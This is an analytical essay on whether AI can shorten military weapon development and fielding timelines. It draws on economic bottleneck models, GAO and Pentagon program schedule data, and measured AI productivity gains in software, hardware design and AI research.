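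There are three problems with applying the model to fielding. First, Kremer assumes that mistakes in different tasks are independent, but testing exists to catch designers' mistakes, so the value of good tests depends on how many faults remain. If AI removes most of the faults, a weak test stage may matter less than it does in the model, where task qualities are multiplied together. Second, the model measures value but not time, so it leaves out the delay when a program improves its tests by making them longer. Third, the owner of a firm profits from fixing its weakest task, while an official who approves a weapon a year sooner may gain little and will probably take the blame if it fails.

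### Moving people and removing checks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker with limited time to this kind of model. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed hours on the remaining tasks and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes the return from automating the others, and automating several at once may be worthwhile even when automating any one alone is not. Labor income can rise because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable.

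In fielding, this benefit depends on whether the people freed from one task can do the remaining ones. Engineers who no longer have to produce drawings can plan trials, look for likely failures and help the factory prepare, but they can't vote in Congress, and most can't fly a test aircraft. I expect the benefit to be largest in small companies, where the same engineers often design and test a product. In a large program, the freed engineers may work for a contractor while the government runs the test range.

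A second response is to remove some of the checks between steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a fixed sequence of necessary steps. A person has to check the result when AI performs a single step, but checks only the last result when AI performs several in a row. For example, AI might find data, analyze it and draft a report, and an analyst would read only the report. A firm may then give AI a step that a person does better, because giving it to the person would interrupt the chain and add a check.

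Reliability limits how many steps AI can usefully chain together. If AI gets each step right 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, a five-step chain succeeds 77 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 95 percent of the time. A modest improvement in AI can therefore suddenly make a long chain worthwhile, even if earlier improvements had little effect.

Demirer and colleagues tested some of this with data on office processes and occupations. The steps AI performed were adjacent more often than chance would produce. Where the steps suited to AI were scattered through a process, people used AI for fewer of them, even after the researchers accounted for their number. This matters for weapons because their development alternates between thinking and physical work. AI might go from a requirement through structural calculations to drawings with a single review at the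 end, but a wind tunnel test in the middle would interrupt that sequence. Two programs in which AI accelerates the same share of the work could therefore save very different amounts of time.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that human capacity to verify AI's work will become the limit on growth as the work itself becomes cheap. Firms then have a reason to use unverified AI output, because each gets the benefit while society bears much of the risk. Using another AI to check the work may create false confidence if both miss the same errors. The equivalent in a weapon program would be an approval office that clears its backlog by reviewing submissions less thoroughly. Weapons would be delivered sooner, but soldiers would discover the faults that the office missed.

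### When growth stays bounded and when it takes off

In these models, the long-run effect of weak links depends on whether and how fast machines eventually take over all essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities. If machines can never do 5 percent of tasks, making them infinitely good at the other 95 percent raises output by a factor of 20 at an elasticity of substitution of one half, and by a factor of less than 4 at their preferred 0.3. Growth then slows to the pace at which people get better at the remaining tasks. If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes. In the intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it, and the outcome depends on the details.

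Aghion and colleagues model an intermediate case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy grows steadily, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income even when machines do almost everything, because the few tasks left to workers are essential and expensive. For the same reason, growth may not explode when AI automates research.

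Jones and Tonetti calibrate a model in which automation produces ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. The infinite income is a mathematical result, not a forecast. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He also warns that someone who damages a single link can do great harm. A military that relies on one test range or one maker of rocket motors already faces this risk.

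Critics object mainly to the timing. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with the 13 percent it quotes for Jones's fastest scenario, because it predicts earlier automation.

Jones and Tonetti's own history gives the critics some support. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87 percent of later productivity growth would have disappeared. They admit that the estimate rests on a "heroic measurement", since they asked an AI research tool which tasks firms had automated and when. With an even lower elasticity of 0.1, the estimate falls to 57 percent. Even then, a forecaster who holds the accelerated share fixed for decades would be leaving out the automation of new tasks, the main source of past growth.

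Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do all useful work, including physical work through machines it controls, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only when there is more of that work or its value rises without limit, and suggests that national security may be one. Under these assumptions, the economy automates every bottleneck, because it would make no sense to keep expanding some essential work while leaving the rest fixed. Output then grows as fast as computing power, or faster if AI also does research, but without a sudden explosion.

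The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption about physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) instead assumes that physical tasks need ten million times as much computing as mental ones. With computing power growing about 22 percent a year, AI takes over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. These inputs are rough, and the 92-year figure depends heavily on the growth rate. If computing power doubled every year instead, the two figures would be about 3 and 27 years. Some physical tasks might also be impossible to automate, which would leave people as a permanent bottleneck.

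Take-off does not always require machines to do everything. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research in which people always keep some tasks, but fewer and fewer. Progress can still accelerate without limit if the share of tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it gets from each unit of computing power both improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. In simulations using estimates from recent AI progress, take-off happens 49 percent of the time. The model covers only mental work and leaves out limits on the computing power available for experiments, so it would need another term to describe research on rocket motors. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, describe a model by Davidson and colleagues with a similar result for the whole economy, where growth can take off despite bottlenecks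 if automation spreads fast enough.

In these models, whether the third premise of the bottleneck argument holds for weapons depends on the date, so a forecast for 2028 and one for 2045 could reasonably differ. But the models describe how much work an economy can do, and none gives a task a minimum duration. More robots can build more prototypes, but they can't shorten a trial that has to run for six months. Technical ability also doesn't give an AI authority, and an AI might be able to judge whether a missile is ready years before any legislature lets it decide.

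### Substitution between kinds of weapon

Even if every program has a low elasticity of substitution between its stages, a military may have a high elasticity of substitution between its weapons. It needs to destroy targets, watch borders and deliver supplies, and can often do these things in several ways. If aircraft are slow to field, it can buy cheap drones or update the software on equipment it already owns. I think this is the most serious objection to the bottleneck argument, because it holds even if every stage of the aircraft program stays as slow as before.

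The stages of one program add up to its total time, but when several programs could meet the same need, the military waits only for the fastest. Suppose the invented aircraft takes 8.4 years with AI-aided design, and a drone that meets the same need takes two. The military waits two years, whatever happens in the aircraft's test program.

The gain in military strength depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a force gets half its strength from aircraft and half from drones, and AI makes drones ten times as effective for the money while aircraft stay the same. If spending on each stays the same, the constant-elasticity formula gives 1.8 times the original strength at an elasticity of one half, 3.2 times at one, and 4.3 times at two. At an elasticity of one half, improving drones alone can never more than double the original strength. There is no such limit at the other two elasticities.

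Spending helps show which case applies. If the elasticity is below one, a sensible buyer spends a smaller share of its money on drones as they get cheaper, as happened with computers. If it is above one, the share rises. But military budgets are a noisy guide, because legislators protect factories in their districts and services protect their favorite programs. The Pentagon's trouble moving even a tiny part of its budget to Replicator suggests that it substitutes much less than it could. A slow budget process can be a bottleneck even when a good alternative exists.

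Substitution also has physical limits. A small drone can replace some artillery shells, but it can't carry a tank across an ocean or hunt a submarine for weeks. Engineers can build larger drones with more range and payload, but these need bigger engines, stronger airframes and more expensive sensors, which make them too costly to lose in trials. Their development then goes through many of the same slow stages as that of the aircraft they were supposed to replace.

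Software has a similar limit. An update can reach units without a new production line, and it may help a radar pick out targets it used to miss or let existing drones fly together, but it can't give a missile more fuel. Software that needs a better sensor or processor has to wait for someone to make and install that hardware.

Many weapons are also complements: each is more useful when a force has the others. Short-range drones need trucks, ships or aircraft to carry them within range of their targets, and air defenses to protect their crews. They may also compete with other weapons for the same explosives, electronics and test ranges. If ten kinds of drone all depend on one supply of batteries, switching to a different drone doesn't avoid the bottleneck. Factory capacity may be a separate limit.

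Finally, the enemy adapts. A force that relies on one cheap drone gives its opponent a strong reason to learn to jam it, and one good jammer may defeat thousands of identical drones. The elasticity is therefore unlikely to be constant. The first drones may easily replace artillery shells because commanders use the drones where they work best, but replacing the last crewed aircraft would mean finding substitutes for them in the missions that drones do worst.

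## What program records show about where the years go

Whether the slow stages make up most of the wait for a weapon is a question of fact. The Pentagon has reported schedule dates for its largest programs since the 1960s, and these records show fairly well how long programs take from formal start to IOC. They show much less about what people were doing during that time, which the fourth premise of the bottleneck argument depends on.

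### GAO's average of over 12 years

GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 104 programs with a combined cost of more than $2.4 trillion. Of these, 75 are MDAPs (the legal category for the costliest weapon programs), 23 are on the middle-tier route and six are future programs. The average of over 12 years covers only some of the MDAPs.

The auditors count the months from program start to initial operational capability (IOC). The start is usually Milestone B, when full engineering begins, but for a few programs it is Milestone A. If a major defense acquisition program began on the middle-tier route, the count starts with that earlier effort. If a program has not reached IOC, the auditors use its currently planned date.

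The 43 major defense acquisition programs that have reached initial operational capability (IOC) took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 have not reached it and are expected to average 149 months, or 12.4 years. The remaining 15 have no IOC date or a classified one. The average for the 60 programs with dates is 11.4 years, so the "over 12 years" figure appears to describe the planned timelines of the unfinished programs. A year earlier, GAO put the average at almost 12 years.

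GAO expects the average time to IOC for unfinished programs to rise further. Six programs have yet to set new IOC dates, mostly because of long delays, so the average doesn't include them. If each takes 16 years, the average will pass 13 years. Eight others have postponed steps that normally come before IOC, such as operational testing or the decision on full-rate production, without officially delaying IOC by a similar amount. GAO doubts that these eight will meet their current IOC dates.

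The average excludes canceled programs, although the need behind them usually remains. The Marine Corps began trying to buy a fast amphibious troop carrier in 1995. Two decades and one cancellation later, it did not expect to field one before 2025, a wait of at least 30 years for the units that needed it.

### Why other studies give about eight years

In 1986, a presidential commission already called an acquisition cycle of ten to fifteen years a central problem, according to *Assessing Weapon System Acquisition Cycle Times* (Van Atta, Kneece and colleagues, 2015). Drezner and Smith (1990) concluded in *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules*, a study for the research organization RAND, that the time to design and develop a weapon had apparently lengthened over the decades, although programs within each decade varied widely.

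Later researchers with larger samples mostly found no such trend. In *Acquisition Cycle Time* (2016), David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, found that the median cycle time had been flat since the late 1980s. *Cycle-times and Cycles of Acquisition Reform* (Dwyer, Tidwell and colleagues, 2020) went back to 1962 and found no significant relationship between when a program started and how long it took. *Buying for the Right Battle* (Etemadi, 2021) gives about eight years for an average major defense acquisition program (MDAP).

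| Study | Programs | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tate | About 100 MDAP subprograms | Usually Milestone B, sometimes A or earlier | IOC or equivalent | Median of about 8 years |
| Dwyer and colleagues | 237 completed and 39 active MDAPs | Milestone B or C, whichever came first | IOC | Averages for completed programs: 6.3 years for fixed-wing aircraft, 6.8 for ships and submarines, 7.7 for helicopters |
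| Etemadi | 162 observations from 2007 to 2018 | Milestone B | IOC or equivalent | About 8 years |
| GAO | 60 MDAPs with public dates | Usually Milestone B, or the start of an earlier middle-tier effort | IOC, achieved or planned | Averages of 11 years (fielded) and 12.4 years (not yet fielded) |

The 8-year and 12-year figures can both be right, partly because the first is a median and the second a mean. If five programs take 6, 7, 8, 9 and 30 years, their median is 8 and their mean is 12. Real programs have a similar long tail. Tate found that a growing number took far longer than the rest, especially among the most expensive programs and those with the most software.

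The average duration also depends on which programs are counted. Etemadi sorts the observations into three groups by cost, quantity and duration. The group with very expensive systems averages 14 years, while the other two average about eight. The mean for the whole sample, weighted by group size, is 10 years.

A snapshot of unfinished programs also overrepresents slow ones. Suppose a military starts one 6-year program and one 18-year program every year. The average program takes 12 years, but at any moment 6 short programs and 18 long ones are under way, and those 24 take 15 years on average. This probably inflates GAO's figure for unfinished programs, though it can't explain why the fielded ones took 11 years.

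Some evidence suggests that programs have recently become faster. The Department of Defense reported that the median time for programs counted from Milestone B or C had fallen from 7.6 to 6.8 years since its 2016 report, while delays against plans had grown because the plans were more aggressive. Antón, who directed acquisition policy analysis at the Pentagon from 2011 to 2016, found statistically significant reductions since 2010 in the time from those milestones to IOC. Part of the improvement could be an illusion, because a program that started in 2012 and has already finished can't be one of the very slow ones. For example, when Dwyer and colleagues counted only finished programs, those begun between 2008 and 2016 looked faster than earlier ones.

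None of these figures measures time from when the military need was first stated. Van Atta and colleagues examined six programs, most of which answered requirements first stated between 2004 and 2010 and planned to reach IOC in 2020 or later. Units waiting for the equipment therefore faced a wait of about ten years at minimum, even if the time from Milestone B was much shorter.

### Approvals and immature technology

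Dwyer and colleagues found no sign that programs moved faster when the Pentagon loosened its oversight, as they should have if approvals took up most of the time. They divided the years from 1962 to 2016 into periods when senior officials reviewed programs closely and periods when they delegated more decisions. Programs begun under close oversight were slightly shorter, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Those programs also kept closer to their original schedules, by a statistically significant margin. The researchers concluded that the technology itself probably determines how long a program takes.

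This is decent evidence against blaming the amount of central review. It's weaker evidence about the approval requirement itself, because programs needed approvals in every period and nobody has observed comparable programs without them.

Van Atta and colleagues also concluded that contract protests, rewritten strategies and similar processes generally delay programs by months, not years. An earlier federal audit found that staff in 24 programs spent an average of two years completing the steps for one milestone review. This doesn't necessarily contradict Van Atta and colleagues, because staff can prepare documents while engineers keep working. The paperwork may add two years to a program or almost nothing, depending on whether it lies on the critical path, which the audit's figure doesn't show.

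Foreign programs suggest that American procedures do not fully explain the long timelines. Dwyer and colleagues put China's J-20 fighter at about 16 years and its Y-20 transport at about 11, even though China often borrows or steals foreign technology. The comparison is rough because the start dates may not be comparable to the American ones.

Immature technology is a better-documented cause of delay. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the middle tier of acquisition between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies, despite the pathway's five-year target. Engineers rate technologies on a nine-level readiness scale, and GAO generally considers one mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in an operational environment. Some programs entered with technologies at level 3 or 4, which is still the laboratory stage. Another 11 programs had not identified their critical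 technologies when they began.

The five-year target covers only the middle-tier effort, which may end long before anything reaches a unit. New engines for the B-52 bomber, for example, are now due 14 years after the program entered the middle-tier route. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years. But it was also a new version of an existing aircraft, so the comparison exaggerates how much technological maturity at entry matters by itself.

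These findings make the third premise harder to apply. AI may help engineers understand a new technology sooner, but the technology can't reach level 7 until a physical prototype has worked. Some of the slow physical work therefore happens years before the stage called testing, in phases whose names suggest research and design.

### An estimate of the accelerated share

None of the studies in the table above reports the accelerated share of the timeline, which is needed to apply Amdahl's law. The best available substitute is a list of milestone dates that Jardine (2019) compiled for missile programs. Its entries for four American Cold War missiles give these durations in months.

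| Missile | Milestone A to B | Milestone B to low-rate production | Low-rate production to IOC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Cruise Missile | Not given | 41 | 78 | 119 from Milestone B |
| Air-Launched Cruise Missile | 35 | 19 | 52 | 106 |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | 37 | 66 | 51 | 154 |
| ATACMS ballistic missile | 40 | 35 | 19 | 94 |

Counting from Milestone A adds about three years to the timeline of each missile for which that date exists. The share of time that passed before low-rate production began also varies a great deal. It was 80 percent for ATACMS but only about half for the Air-Launched Cruise Missile.

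ATACMS has the most complete entry. The program took 40 months to get from Milestone A to Milestone B, then 13 more to reach the critical design review, where engineers show that the detailed design is ready to build. Developmental testing began 24 months later and took 9 months. Operational testing started 3 months after it ended and lasted 3 months, and the missile reached IOC 2 months later.

If AI speeds up only the 13 months of detailed design, which is a cautious assumption, it accelerates 14 percent of the total time, and the overall speed-up is at most 1.16 times. If it also speeds up everything between Milestones A and B, a generous assumption, the share rises to 56 percent and the limit to 2.3 times.

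| Assumption | Accelerated share | Ceiling | Total if that work goes ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | None | 1 | 94 months |
| Cautious: detailed design only | 14 percent | 1.16 | 82 months |
| Generous: everything up to the critical design review | 56 percent | 2.3 | 46 months |

If a 12-year program divided its time the same way, the ceilings would leave it at 10.3 and 5.2 years. But there is no good reason to think a submarine or a satellite resembles one missile from the 1980s. The figures are mainly useful for showing how much the answer depends on classification. For example, people may have spent the 24 months between the design review and the first tests building missiles, writing software, or waiting for parts. If half of that time was work that AI could do, the generous share would rise to 69 percent and the ceiling to 3.2.

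Formal testing took only 12 of the 94 months, so by the recorded dates it was not the main bottleneck for this missile. The stages also overlapped. The Army approved low-rate production two months before the recorded start of developmental testing, and the missile reached IOC three months before the decision on full-rate production.

A proper estimate would need data that the standard records leave out:

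- The date when the military recognized the need. Van Atta and colleagues note that no accessible database systematically records even the later decision to look for a piece of equipment, and the program reports they checked began at Milestone B.
- The time that people spent thinking, building, testing and waiting within each phase.
- The critical path, which would show whether a month saved in one task would have brought IOC any closer.
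- The time spent repairing faults, along with the stage in which each fault arose.

The last item could change the estimate a lot. Van Atta and colleagues studied 115 delayed programs for the Pentagon's operational testing office. Performance problems that testers discovered contributed to the delays in 87 of them. Many of these faults presumably came from earlier design work, so AI-aided design might prevent some of them. However, most of the programs had several causes of delay, and the analysis does not give the months lost to each.

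### Why a long phase could have been shorter

Even perfect data on past programs would show only how long a phase took, which is often longer than necessary. Fugate and Manring (2016) write in *Major DoD Acquisition Program Schedule Analytics* that schedules may follow commanders' expectations, available budgets, guesses and politics instead of data from similar programs. A program funded over eight years will tend to take eight years, even if the engineers could have finished in six. Drezner and Smith found no strong association between a plan's length and how well the program kept to it, and concluded that short plans can sometimes succeed.

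GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes how the budget process also encourages officials to award large development contracts early, because they may lose funds to another program if they don't spend them quickly. The program then has a contractor and a fixed plan before anyone knows whether the technology works. The resulting years appear in the records as development time, though a different budget process might have avoided some of them.

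There is also evidence that some programs have a minimum duration. Tate describes research by Gene Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, who rated the complexity of space probes and compared it with their development time. More complex probes took longer, and nearly all the partial or complete failures were probes that NASA tried to finish faster than Bearden's estimate for their complexity. That minimum applied to the engineering methods of the time, though, and better tools might lower it.

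### Whether software sets the pace

Tate (2016) argues in *Software Development May Drive Future Acquisition Cycle Times* that software was becoming the slowest part of complex weapons to develop. If so, AI can do much of the work that causes the delay, and the bottleneck argument is much weaker for those weapons.

To test the idea, Tate used COCOMO-II, a standard model for estimating software effort, to plot development time against lines of code, then added recent software-heavy programs to the same chart. The unadjusted curve ran just below the programs' actual durations, as it should if a program can't finish before its software does. For programs with a few million lines of code or more, the model predicted that the software alone would take about a decade.

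This is suggestive, but a weapon with more software usually has more of other things too, such as sensors to integrate and functions to test. Program size could produce the same pattern even if hardware caused the delay. Tate also had to choose the model's settings for difficulty, and different choices would have moved the curve.

Later evidence is mixed. The Pentagon's median program duration fell after 2016, but it should have risen if software had come to limit most programs. The rise in GAO's average is consistent with a narrower version of Tate's claim, that software limits the most complex programs, but immature hardware would explain it equally well. GAO lists software deficiencies, immature technology and poor test results among the causes of recent delays. In two of the Navy programs that Van Atta and colleagues studied, a radar and a jammer, the main technical risk was a new kind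 of chip.

A program's software development method seems to affect its speed. In Etemadi's data, 26 of the 78 observations with "waterfall" development, which fixes the requirements first and then builds in sequence, were in the slowest quarter. Only 7 of the 71 with "agile" development, which delivers working software in short cycles, were that slow. But program managers chose the method, and they may have used agile development mainly on easier systems.

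Software probably determines the schedule in a minority of programs, such as ground control systems for satellites, and contributes to delay in many more. AI that writes code could help these programs a lot. Tate thought the only ways to field complex systems faster were to ask for less software or to make major breakthroughs in producing it.

More coding capacity doesn't shorten a project proportionally. Tate cites classic research showing that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later, and that developers keep discovering new work as they go. AI might avoid some of the coordination problems of large human teams, but it would still need the actual radar or aircraft to test how its code behaves.

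Hardware would also soon become the limit again. Suppose a program's software takes ten years and its hardware, developed alongside, takes eight. If AI makes software development twice as fast, the software is ready after five years, but the program still takes eight. Even if the software took no time at all, the program would finish only two years sooner, a speed-up of 1.25 times.

Tate says that computer-aided design, simulation and better manufacturing tools made hardware designers much more productive, and suggests that this is why program durations stayed flat while weapons became far more complex. On this account, the military used the gain mostly to build more ambitious weapons, much as Gustafson's colleagues used faster computers to run bigger simulations. If it treats AI-written code the same way, the next fighter will have many times as much software and take about as long to field.

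## Measured effects of AI on single tasks and on whole projects

Hardly any of the programs in the Pentagon's records used modern AI, so the records can't show how much faster engineers work with it. Researchers have measured this mostly in software and at the companies that build AI. Some timed developers on single tasks, and others tracked the output of whole organizations. There are rough figures for both task speed and total output at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and they differ by a factor of about six.

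### Trials with software developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known controlled trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

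The slowdown finding is out of date because the tools have since improved greatly. But the developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because several later figures rely on people's reports about their own work.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR distrusted these numbers because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Those were presumably the tasks where AI helps most, so the trial probably understated the time saved. As AI improves, it becomes harder to find developers willing to work without it for comparison. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions another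 method, automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would time only the task, not the whole project. If a developer finishes in one hour instead of two, the release may come an hour sooner, or the code may wait an extra hour for a busy reviewer.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. On coding and optimization tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

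A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that engineers work 27 times faster, because the model fails half the time on tasks of that length and somebody has to find the failures. Engineers would want to know the horizon at 99 percent reliability, but METR doesn't report one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short.

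The trend still gives people who expect compression solid evidence. If it continues, in less than two years models will handle tasks that take people 2,000 hours, about a working year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would change the date when models reach the 2,000-hour horizon by only about four months.

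AI models are weakest at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Liang's model of human effort, in which an agent can correct itself if a computer can check the result, while a person has to inspect everything else. Weapon design includes both kinds of work. Software can check whether a wing spar will bear a given load, but a person has to decide whether 50 kilometers of extra range justify a heavier missile.

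METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole.

### Faster researchers and faster progress at Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week METR study, conducted between August and October 2026, of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The METR team examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

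The factor of two is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

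Anthropic's staff informally say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains in three steps how a gain that large could produce only a doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

1. A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into training and on how efficiently the software uses it. If only the software side speeds up, it has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
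2. Researchers find software improvements by having ideas and testing them, and the tests need computing power too. Cotra assumes that labor and computing for experiments matter about equally. Researchers then have to work faster by the square of the required gain, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After months of rapid progress, sustaining the pace takes still more labor, perhaps ten times the original amount.

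The result is close to the staff's own figure of 12, but this is weak confirmation, because Cotra worked backwards from the doubling with rough assumptions and METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge their own speed-up.

The assumption in the second step matters a great deal for weapons. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of one, so extra thinking can always make up for some missing experiments. Amdahl's law allows much less substitution. Both can fit the same observation, a 12-fold speed-up of researchers and a doubling of progress, and Amdahl's law does so if 55 percent of the work is accelerated. But they give different predictions if researchers become faster still.

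| Speed-up of researchers | Overall speed-up, Amdahl's law | Overall speed-up, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 | 6.9 |

One year of evidence from one company isn't enough to determine which column is right. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, which favors the right-hand column, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so at least one person who knew the field well underestimated how much of the gain on single tasks would carry over to whole projects.

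Thinking can replace experiments in AI research partly because a good researcher can tell from a small, cheap run whether a large one is worthwhile. Missile engineers similarly test a motor on a stand before flying it. But the government will still want to see the missile fly, whereas Anthropic can decide for itself how much evidence it needs.

### Code written and software delivered

By contrast, Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code by October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

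In late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps researchers build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His judgment about causes could be consistent with the rate measured in the October report, although it sounds like a reversal. If progress gets harder every year, a lab may need a lot of help from AI just to keep its usual pace. More frequent releases don't settle the matter, because they show output per year rather than delay.

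The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to its effect on tasks or projects. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI's share of Google's new code rose from 50 percent in the fall of 2025 to 75 percent in April 2026. A survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the software company Sonar put the average at 42 percent for 2025, but it included code that AI had only assisted with. Neither figure accounts for the time people spent deciding what to build, checking the code, or fixing it later.

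Code volume probably also greatly overstates how much development has sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, while METR estimates that the company's progress has doubled. The two figures have different baselines, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give the size of the overstatement.

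Some of the work has moved to reviewers. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), a report by the software company Faros AI, analyzed data from more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. Developers on teams that used AI heavily completed 21 percent more tasks and merged 98 percent more code changes, but changes took 91 percent longer to review. Across whole companies, Faros found no significant link between AI use and better delivery. Teams chose how much AI to use, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI lengthened the reviews, but longer reviews are what the queueing models predict when a team produces more drafts without adding reviewers.

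These queues may be temporary. The 2024 survey by DORA, a Google research program on software delivery, linked more AI use to slightly slower delivery. The 2025 survey linked it to faster delivery, though still to less stable releases. Companies can also shorten the queues by letting AI review code, but the reviewing AI may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote it. A company can take that risk with a web page that it can repair in an hour, but not with the flight controls of a crewed aircraft.

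### Hardware design

For hardware, engineers and companies mostly publish the time saved on a calculation or a part, and rarely on a whole program.

One important tool is the surrogate model. Engineers run thousands of detailed simulations, for example of the airflow around different wings, and train a neural network on the results. The network can then estimate the drag of a new wing in seconds, while the full simulation might take hours. The estimates are reliable mainly for shapes similar to those in the training data, so engineers still need to run the full simulation on their preferred designs and then do physical tests.

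A speed-up factor in the thousands can therefore save little time. The ATACMS missile spent 13 of its 94 months in detailed design. If waiting for simulations took up a fifth of that stage, making every simulation instant would have saved 2.6 months, or less than 3 percent of the total. The benefit would be larger if engineers used the surrogate to search many more designs and found one that failed fewer tests, but measuring that would require following the missile through testing.

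*NASA Turns to AI to Design Mission Hardware* (2023) describes a small example that includes some manufacturing. NASA engineer Ryan McClelland uses software to design brackets and supports for spacecraft and telescopes. A person specifies where the part attaches and what loads it must bear, and the software produces a design in an hour or two. The parts weigh up to two thirds less than ordinary ones. An engineer can have a prototype in as little as a week. Most of that week is now spent on work other than design, so a faster algorithm would hardly shorten it, and brackets are seldom on a mission's critical path anyway.

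In 2026, reports also said that AI had cut Chinese weapon development from years to months. UDLAP, a Mexican university whose Global Observatory covers the subject, cites a May 27 *South China Morning Post* story, "AI is massively increasing China's new weapon development speed: scientists". But UDLAP describes many current experiments as exploratory and limited to non-sensitive research. China isolates its classified weapons work from the public internet, and language models are largely unavailable on those networks. Experiments outside them can't show how soon a new weapon reaches a Chinese unit, though they may show faster calculations or design studies, so the reports should not be used to estimate fielding time.

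### Targets per day in the Maven system

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, speeds up one step of the American military's work by helping staff find and process targets. Computer vision raised the number of targets they could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, according to an intelligence official whom Steckler cites. After Palantir added Claude, the number rose to 5,000, at least 50 times the original figure.

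During the first 38 days of the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets. That is about 340 a day, or 7 percent of what Maven could apparently process. The gap suggests that something other than target processing limited the pace of the strikes, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions, the time commanders needed for decisions, or the number of targets worth hitting. However, commanders may not have wanted to strike more, and the official's figures may not refer to this campaign alone. Steckler adds that the larger number of strikes did not bring strategic success.

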